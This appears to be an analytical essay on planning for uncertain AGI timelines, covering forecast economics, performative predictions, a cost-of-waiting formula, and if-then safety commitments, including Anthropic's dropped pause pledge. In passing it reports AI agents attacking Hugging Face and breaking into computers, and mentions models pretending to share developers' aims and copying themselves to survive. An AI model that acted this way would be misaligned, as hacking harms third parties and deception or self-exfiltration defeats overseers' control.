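Their model also helps explain how heavy spending can coexist with low interest rates. In the model, expected long-term growth rises to about 7 per cent a year. Under the simple formula with γ at 1, a rise to that level from, say, 2 per cent would add five points to the interest rate. The model's safe rate rises by only about half a point, because growth becomes so uncertain that people save more as a precaution. An investor who wanted to bet on AGI would therefore do better to look at shares than at bonds.

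Share prices aren't a reliable guide to dates either. Andrews and Farboodi note that an AI company could make large profits by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, which would do little for the wider economy. Chow and colleagues add that higher interest rates make distant profits less valuable today, so even investors who expected explosive growth might not pay more for shares.

### Employers, insurers and universities

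IBM is the closest well-known example of an employer acting on a predicted date. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or suspend hiring for back-office jobs such as those in human resources. He said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of about 26,000 such jobs over five years.

IBM's decision came with a five-year forecast, but the forecast was about routine office work, not AGI. IBM could also start hiring again within weeks if the software fell short, so Krishna did not need to be very sure of the forecast. Hyundai and others have ordered humanoid robots, but the dates in those plans are the companies' own targets for installing the machines.

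No comparably well-known decision by an insurer or a university cites a year for AGI. This isn't surprising for most insurers, because they usually renew liability policies every year. An insurer that thinks AI will cause more accidents in 2032 can wait until 2031 to raise the price. Life insurers and pension funds have less freedom to wait, because they make promises that last for decades.

A university has a stronger reason to use a forecast. A new course may take two years to design and approve, and its first students would then need four years to finish their degrees and start looking for work. Those six years are about as long as it takes to train a priest, so on the invented forecast a university faces the same one-in-four chance that AGI arrives first. But it would also need to know what employers will want from graduates after AGI, which it can't learn from a date. Teaching students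 to use existing AI is a much safer choice.

Some managers have surely quietly cancelled a vacancy after reading a forecast. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, because a company that cuts jobs can blame AI when the real reason is weak sales, or the reverse.

### How a promise can bring its own date closer

Sociologists call a prediction performative if it changes what people do and so affects whether it comes true. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how this happens with new technologies in *Promising Technology* (1993). Researchers promise that something will soon be possible. A funder believes them and pays for staff and equipment. Plans and contracts then turn the promise into a requirement, so the researchers have to deliver what they had only said would be possible. Sceptical competitors may join in because they fear being left out.

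Mads Borup and colleagues, including van Lente, brought this research together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Barkett summarises them as arguing that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true.

Moore's law is a common example of a prediction that was probably accurate partly because so many companies were working to it. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers later wrote shared roadmaps around a similar pace. A firm that made lenses for chip factories had to have its next lens ready on time because it expected everyone else to be ready.

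OpenAI has followed some of the same steps. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports that it raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, with the stated aim of funding research towards AGI. OpenAI has since committed to buying computing power, and its suppliers are building data centres to provide it. It now needs products that earn enough to pay its bills, whatever its staff privately think about when AGI will arrive.

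Investment prompted by a predicted date doesn't guarantee that AGI will arrive by then. AGI may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet and that money can't buy, and the early AI laboratories lost support when their promises failed. Expecting AGI early could also delay it by raising interest rates. If investors came to expect 10 per cent growth and the real interest rate rose from 3 to 11 per cent, a company that borrowed $100 billion for data centres would owe $11 billion a year in real interest instead of $3 billion. Some data centres would no longer be worth building, which might slow progress towards AGI.

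### Two critical studies of AGI promises

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype". Ordinary hype lasts a few years, until people see whether the product works. Deep hype concerns a change to all of civilisation at some vague future date, so it is very hard to prove wrong and can attract money for much longer. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it going. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and what it would be worth. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

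On timing, he claims that company heads' changing dates often reflect funding rounds and competition. He collects several of their predictions:

- In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028.
- In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.
- A month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that it could come as early as 2026, or much later.
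- In June 2025 Demis Hassabis expected AGI to begin around 2030.

These dates don't fit the theory very well. Belsunces Gonçalves describes a horizon that keeps receding, but if "a few thousand" means about 3,000, Altman's date is roughly 2032, and all four predictions fall within about six years of one another. Legg made his long before there was a boom to finance. To show that funding affects the dates, somebody would have to list every prediction that a company head made and compare them with the company's fundraising. Belsunces Gonçalves didn't do this. His paper is theoretical, he gives no rule for choosing the statements he discusses, and he says that ChatGPT helped him find some of his material. (He also places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing in May, but dates it to March.)

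His argument also partly assumes its conclusion. He calls AGI a fiction because it is not technically feasible, but he acknowledges that researchers disagree about this. If AGI is feasible, a company head who says so may be exaggerating or may be right. His point about vagueness is still a good one, because an investor who puts money into "AGI" without a definition or a date has no agreed point at which to ask for the money back.

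Barkett's narrower study closely compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about 1,000 words long and sounds like prophecy, while Amodei's is about 10,000 and sounds like science. Barkett found that both writers make the same four moves. They distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions, present AGI as the next stage of history, admit to risks without letting them change the conclusion, and make companies like their own seem necessary without mentioning their commercial interests.

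Amodei, for example, criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, but then predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years and says he is open to 1,000 years' worth. Barkett thinks leaders with such different styles would not have ended up with the same structure in their essays unless their position pushed them towards it. He acknowledges that he studied how the essays work and not whether readers believed them, so he can't say whether they affected any investment or changed any employer's plans.

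Two essays are also a small sample for inferring a pressure on every leading company. The writers could have influenced each other, or just shared an opinion. Amodei has since argued publicly that the industry can choose to go more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability.

### Forecasts that lead people to slow down

People's responses to a forecast can also help make it wrong. If a city warns that a road will be jammed at five o'clock, enough drivers may leave early to keep it clear. In July 2026, AI company employees asked the American government to help slow development in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei asked for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate. Altman said he agreed.

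Two extra years could be very useful to a slow institution. On the invented forecast, a rule that takes four years to prepare has an 80 per cent chance of being ready before AGI arrives. If everyone delays AGI by two years, that chance rises to 90 per cent, assuming the risk of an early arrival is spread evenly over the four years.

But agreeing with an essay doesn't delay anything. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to the outside evaluators, who can inspect a model without slowing its development. Companies also have a reason to wait for one another, since one that stops alone may lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't. And one official who hears that superintelligence is two years away may want a pause, while another may want to make sure that China doesn't get there first.

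Forecasts also do not cause every delay. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the employees' letter and two months before Amodei's essay. A company that stops training a model because its agents have broken into somebody's computers would probably have stopped regardless of when it expected AGI.

### How could anyone tell whether a prediction caused progress?

Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, as Hassabis broadly expects. His supporters will say he understood the technology, and sociologists may say his prediction brought in the money that made it happen. We couldn't tell from the date alone who was right, and both could be partly right.

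Comparing public forecasts with private ones would be useful, because a prediction that nobody else has read can't have attracted investors. If researchers had sealed their predicted dates and turned out to be as accurate as the famous optimists, that would suggest foresight rather than the effect of investment. Companies could start sealing predictions now at almost no cost, although somebody independent would have to keep all of them, including those that turn out to be wrong.

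The order of events also matters. If investors put money in after a bold promise but before any better results, and progress followed, the promise probably helped. If they invested only after the results, they may have been responding to the technology. The order is hard to use as evidence in the AI boom because companies made promises and released better models at the same time. Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, after years of talk about AGI but only two months after the release of ChatGPT.

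A better test would use a change in funding that has nothing to do with AI's prospects, such as a banking crisis that hits one company's lenders and spares another's. If only the first company's progress slowed, economists could estimate how much the funding had contributed to progress. They would then need to estimate how much of the funding had come because of predictions.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. So the simple story that predictions attract money, which buys more chips and speeds up progress, does not explain that acceleration. It may still explain much of the earlier progress, and Anthropic could not have trained its models without investors who believed in them.

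Forecasts that state their conditions would be the most useful evidence about delays. The AI Futures Project's staff expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development, so its arrival in 2029 after a deliberate slowdown would not prove them wrong. But forecasters could blame a slowdown for any late arrival, so somebody would need to show that it happened. If companies that agreed to slow down fell behind their schedules while others kept to theirs, the agreement was probably responsible. If they all fell behind by about the same amount, they had more likely run into the same technical problem. This comparison would require each company to record its planned training dates before it agreed to change them.

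## How can an institution decide when the date is unknown?

A ministry that has to choose this year whether to start writing rules for AGI must do so before anyone knows which forecasters were right. It can decide without settling on a date, but it needs a rough idea of what would be lost by waiting another year. People who disagree about when AGI will come can sometimes agree about that. The ministry can also choose measures that would be useful on almost any date, or promise to act when a particular event happens. The last option is less neat than it sounds, since the company best known for trying it dropped its most important promise in February 2026.

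### Deep uncertainty and Collingridge's dilemma

An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but it has good records of how many usually do. Nobody has such records for AGI. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them, and with AGI they agree on neither. One forecaster extends a trend in software tasks, another surveys researchers, and planners have no track record for judging which of them to believe. A planner can still write down F(t), the chance that AGI arrives within t years, but should treat the numbers as one opinion among several.

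Waiting until somebody knows more can make a technology harder to control, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily because few depend on it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town council could easily have kept cars out of the centre in 1905, but had little idea why it should. By 1965 the reasons were clear, but half the town drove to work. The European Parliament faced the early lack of knowledge with AI in 2017, when its definition of smart robots left out chatbots.

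Collingridge advised people to keep their decisions, and the technology itself, easy to change, so that a mistake does less harm by the time they discover it. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. His advice is good for a rule about chatbots but less reassuring for superintelligence, because a system that could disempower humanity might not leave anyone able to correct the mistake.

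### What does another year of waiting cost?

A measure with a lead time of L years has a probability F(L) of being late if the ministry starts now, and F(L + 1) if it starts next year. Waiting therefore adds F(L + 1) − F(L) to the chance of being late. Let H be the loss from being late and s the saving from waiting a year, such as a year of salaries and compliance costs. The ministry should start now if

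H × [F(L + 1) − F(L)] > s

Take an invented ministry that would lose £1 billion by being late and save £20 million by waiting a year. It has two forecasts, both with a median of 2038. The broad one is the invented forecast used throughout, with a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2030, 50 per cent by 2038 and 80 per cent by 2055, spread evenly between those dates. The narrow one gives only a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2034, also spread evenly, and then 10 percentage points for each year from 2035 to 2042. The ministry is considering a licensing scheme that takes four years and a reform of education that takes twelve:

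| Measure | Forecast | Extra chance of being late | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing (4 years) | Broad | 3.75 points | £37.5 million | Start now |
| Licensing (4 years) | Narrow | 1.25 points | £12.5 million | Wait |
| Education (12 years) | Broad | 1.8 points | £18 million | Wait |
| Education (12 years) | Narrow | 10 points | £100 million | Start now |

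The two forecasts have the same median but lead to opposite choices about both measures, because each choice depends on how much probability falls in the year just after the measure would be ready. Under the broad forecast, the education reform already has a 50 per cent chance of being late, and another year's delay raises that chance only slightly. Under the narrow forecast, the same delay falls in one of the years when arrival is most likely.

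"Wait" means wait a year and then repeat the calculation. On the narrow forecast, if AGI had not arrived, the ministry would keep postponing the licensing scheme until the end of 2030 and then start it. The four-year wait would raise the chance of being late by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of £50 million, but save nearly £80 million. "Start now" needs a further check because the formula only compares it with a one-year delay. A ten-year delay might still be cheaper if the danger falls steeply later.

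A ministry that trusts neither forecast can use the formula to calculate a threshold for acting. Dividing s by H gives 2 per cent, so it should start the licensing scheme if it thinks AGI has more than a 2 per cent chance of arriving in the fifth year from now. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, or roughly 1.5 points a year, which is just below the threshold. Metaculus users' median of 2032 implies a yearly chance far above it. If being late would cost £2 billion, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent, and both forecasts would probably justify starting.

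The formula leaves out several things, most importantly what a ministry could learn by waiting. It may discover, for example, that it needs rules for chatbots and not for robots. If v is the value of what it expects to learn in a year, it should start now only if the expected cost of waiting exceeds s + v. Early in a technology's life, v may be much larger than s, but a ministry learns little by waiting if nobody there is following the technology.

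H is also not really a fixed sum. Being a month late is better than being ten years late, and a half-finished licensing scheme may be better than none. Starting can also do damage if the rule is bad and hard to repeal. If H includes the end of humanity, almost any saving looks trivial in comparison. Sarma and colleagues warn that such arguments can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

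### The lead time is a guess too

The European Union's AI Act shows how a lead time can grow. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added rules for general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024. Companies were to meet its requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026, with another year for AI built into products that already had their own safety rules.

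In July 2026, days before the first of these deadlines, the EU moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first set of duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, instead of a little over five. If a similar law were proposed today and took as long, AGI would have about a 30 per cent chance of arriving before the first duties applied under the broad forecast, compared with 25 per cent on the original timetable. These periods understate the lead time, because the Commission had been working on the subject before 2021.

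The Act was not designed for AGI. The postponement may have been sensible, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and rules don't protect people if companies don't know how to follow them. Still, a planner who counted on five years in 2021 would have been wrong by 16 months, and would have found out only at the end.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* is about how to plan when the forecast covers a wide range of dates. He argues that nobody should have short or long timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable. Someone who is sure AGI will arrive by 2029 has to believe that nearly all the experts who expect it later are wrong, and someone who is sure it will arrive in the 2040s has to believe the same about those who expect it sooner.

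Ord thinks policymakers tend to make two mistakes when they hear that the date is uncertain. Some pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when AGI is close and only crude options are left.

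Planning only for the most likely period is also a mistake. Ord reads Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast as giving AI that matches top experts a 28 per cent chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after that and 24 per cent later. A government that prepared only for the next term would be ignoring a 65 per cent chance that such AI arrives at another time.

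The later AGI arrives, the less the world will resemble the present one. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the field, and American limits on chip exports may have pushed China to build its own strong chip industry. A plan that depends on good relations with today's leading companies could be useless by then. He also worries that people who compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge now will regret it if AGI comes under somebody else.

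If AGI arrives late, there will also be time for work that starts slowly. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for the chance that AGI comes first.

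There is still a serious case for leaning towards early dates. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord himself accepts much of it. Work aimed at the next few years is more concrete, fewer people are doing it, and it deals with the period when society is least prepared. Preparations for 2028 may still be useful in 2040, but an institute that opens in 2035 cannot help in 2028. Ord objects to everybody making the same bet. He thinks governments do too little about early arrival, while the specialists who worry most about AI may do too little about late arrival.

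### What the RAND report recommends

Sarma and colleagues draw similar conclusions from defence planning. Military planners prepare for a Chinese attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether an attack is plausible, whether it would matter and whether they are ready. The RAND report's first recommendation, in April 2026, was to treat AGI forecasts the same way, as scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to plan around.

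Its second recommendation is to prepare plans for early AGI and decide in advance what evidence would make officials reconsider them. The third is to ask forecasters how dates would change under different policies, because a bare 20 per cent chance gives a minister no idea whether anything she does would alter it. The other five concern evidence:

- Funders should support a wider range of forecasting methods and bring in economists and historians of technology.
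- Outsiders should test the influential forecasting models and try to break them.
- Independent bodies should keep creating new tests of AI, since the old ones soon become too easy.
- Monitoring should be much more frequent than once a year, in case progress is fast.
- AI companies should measure how much of their own research AI is doing, in a form they could later share.

The report also advises on the timing of particular policies. Security agencies should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive. Governments also have to set up programmes to help displaced workers years before jobs start to disappear, because a retraining programme that hasn't started can't help people when an insurer replaces half its staff in a month.

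These recommendations are sensible, but some would benefit the people making them. RAND lists itself among the organisations already doing parts of the testing work, and wants funders to expand that work. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the earliest forecasts are right, many of their preparations won't be ready in time and AI will overtake most of the research they propose.

### Is it worth refining the dates?

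Some campaigners think forecasters have already done enough. They argue that a project worth doing only if AGI arrives in 2031, and not in 2034, is too fragile. They have seen people abandon promising work that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster but worse alternatives. Others argue that careful forecasts have persuaded officials who would otherwise have focused on other problems to take AGI seriously. Sarma and colleagues add that better forecasting helps governments know what to watch and makes a surprise less likely, even if it never produces a reliable arrival year.

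The ministry's formula suggests that research is worth much more if it can show whether the broad or the narrow forecast is closer to the truth than if it only refines one of them. On the broad forecast, AGI has a 3.75 per cent chance of arriving in the year after the licensing scheme would be ready. A new survey that cut this to 3 per cent would not change the decision, because both figures are above the 2 per cent threshold. For the education reform, the chance is 1.8 per cent, so a small revision could change the decision, but starting a year too soon would waste only about £2 million. If the narrow forecast is right and the ministry delays the education reform for a year, however, it loses £80 million on balance.

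Short-range forecasts may help an institution decide whose judgement to trust. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected predictions of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI specialists and superforecasters expected too little progress. By the second year the specialists had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating it. An institution can use these results when weighing AGI dates from the same kinds of people, although someone who predicts next year's test scores well can still be bad at predicting the 2040s.

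### Four ways to act without a date

Institutions can combine four methods, each of which goes wrong in its own way:

| Method | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that help under any date | Do what would be worth having in 2030 or in 2050 | They may be too weak if AGI comes early |
| A portfolio across dates | Have different people prepare for different dates | Everyone chooses the same date, or each effort is too small |
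| Review and expiry clauses | Force a new decision on a fixed day | People renew the rule out of habit, or the day comes too late |
| Triggers | Let an observable event set off the decision | People dispute the event or move the threshold |

Measures that help whenever AGI arrives are the easiest to defend. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems, track their progress and set up international forums. None of this depends on what kind of system AGI turns out to be. People can agree on these measures because they require so little, which is also their weakness. A government with excellent testers might know in 2029 that a model was extremely dangerous and still have no legal power to stop the company from running it.

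A portfolio allows for stronger measures, because each part can suit one range of dates. Ord gives the example of building a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if AGI is two years away but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away. A large government can pay one team to write an emergency plan for 2028 and another to redesign schools for 2045. A town council with one official for everything digital can't do this and has to rely on others to cover the dates it neglects. Somebody also needs to look at the whole portfolio, and Ord says he isn't sure how existing work on AI risk is divided between early and late dates.

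Review clauses require an institution to reconsider a rule on a fixed date, and expiry clauses end the rule unless somebody renews it. Both suit Collingridge's advice because they make mistakes easier to undo. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required the Commission to consider every year whether to change the Act's list of high-risk uses. But legislators can renew a rule without much thought. The United States Congress gave many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made most of them permanent in 2006.

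Choosing the right interval is also hard. Anthropic used to require a full evaluation of its models every three months. The company admits in its version history (Anthropic, 2026) that it finished one round three days late, and explains that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That seems fair, but a model can improve a great deal in six months.

### If-then commitments

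A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that sets off a decision in place of a calendar date. The original agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied Microsoft's rights to one such event, the arrival of AGI. In AI safety, the usual form is an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model can do some dangerous thing.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example about weapons of mass destruction. A company or regulator first names a "tripwire capability", an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra precautions. Developers whose models lack the ability are spared the expense of those precautions. Developers whose models have it must train them to refuse harmful requests and also protect the model weights from theft, since anyone who obtains the weights can undo that training.

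The promise is appealing because people don't have to agree on a date. Someone who thinks models will never be able to help build a weapon can sign it willingly because they expect never to have to act on it, while someone who thinks models will be able to next year gets a promise of protection.

A trigger doesn't shorten a lead time, though. If the precautions take four years to prepare and the company starts only when the model crosses the line, they will be four years late. The trigger has to come well before the danger, or the company has to do most of the work in advance.

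### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first large set of if-then commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of ability with levels of protection. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models improved faster than the company could protect them.

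The policy partly worked. Anthropic (2026) says it led the company to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on its third level of protection in May 2025. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU wrote some of the ideas into law.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Its main reason was that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because less careful rivals would then set the pace. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for. It also complained that governments had moved slowly and that no single firm could achieve some of the protections later models would need.

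Another reason, which matters more to anyone designing a trigger, is that Anthropic had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models.

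The threshold for AI research shows the same difficulty. Under the old policy, one threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that it was getting harder to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced it with a higher threshold that the old policy had kept for later. A model would cross the higher threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

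Even the new threshold may be hard to apply. METR put Anthropic's acceleration at between 1.1 and 2.9 times. It was comparing with a different period, but a range that wide would make it very hard to tell whether progress had doubled.

A company also has a reason not to notice that it has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing one could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive protections or pause, which gave it an incentive to decide that it had not crossed one. The 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version onwards it could do so if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections.

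Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came round to it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would break. They also welcome the regular risk reports Anthropic must now publish, which cover some models used only inside the company. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and usually judges its own progress.

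Others were angrier, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust safety promises from any AI laboratory. They have a point, because the pledge was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it when doing so became difficult. When a company drops a demanding promise shortly before it might apply, the public has little reason to rely on its next one.

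Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that the model is safe, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it can't yet match. In April it added a sentence to clarify that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but that sentence doesn't require it to pause.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, the hero has his sailors tie him up and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Anthropic, however, could release itself from its commitment. A trigger would be stronger if an outside body, in practice a regulator, decided whether the event had happened and could enforce the response, and if competitors faced the same trigger.

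*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises a different objection, that people get used to things they once found alarming. It suggests that someone in 2020 might have named deceptive behaviour as a reason to halt AI development, including a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and companies have not halted development. The essay proposes that they act as if they had promised in 2020 to halt if this happened.

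A promise made in 2020 might have been a bad one. Anthropic's first policy treated signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter protections. In 2024 the company decided that the abilities it had in mind didn't justify those protections, and made the threshold a prompt for further tests instead. It may have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a commitment because it learned something or because it was no longer willing to keep it. That is another argument for letting somebody else decide.

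Sarma and colleagues conclude that triggers should prompt a reassessment, not an automatic response. They suggest as triggers an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Officials would then have to reconsider any plan that assumed a late arrival. This avoids committing a government to a response that no longer makes sense, but it also lets a reluctant government reconsider its plans and then do nothing. A reasonable compromise is to fix some modest steps in advance, such as an outside inspection within 30 days, and leave drastic ones to judgement. Even this needs better measurements, because METR can't reliably measure tasks longer than 16 hours.

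### Does planning for early AGI neglect present harms?

Biased software already turns down job applicants, and some teenagers have hurt themselves after talking to chatbots. A regulator that assigns five of its ten specialists to AGI has only five left for people who need help today. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff, and add that badly designed rules for future systems could protect large companies from smaller competitors and discourage useful research. Nobody could measure how much research was lost this way.

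One reply is that much of the work on present harms overlaps with preparing for AGI. Inspectors who know how to test whether a model helps with weapons can learn to test whether it discriminates, and a law that makes companies report accidents is useful whether the accident involves a chatbot or a superintelligence. Dealing with present harms also gives regulators practice, since an agency that has never made a company fix a faulty hiring program is unlikely to manage a confrontation over AGI.

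But an emergency plan for AGI does nothing for a rejected job applicant, so a regulator sometimes has to choose between preparing for AGI and addressing a present harm. The ministry's formula can help, because a present harm needs no forecast. If a harm already costs £50 million a year and a rule would end it, delaying the rule by a year costs £50 million for certain. Delaying the licensing scheme by a year costs an expected £37.5 million on the broad forecast. A ministry that can start only one of the two this year should therefore deal with the present harm first. If being late for AGI would cost £10 billion instead of £1 billion, it should start with the licensing scheme.
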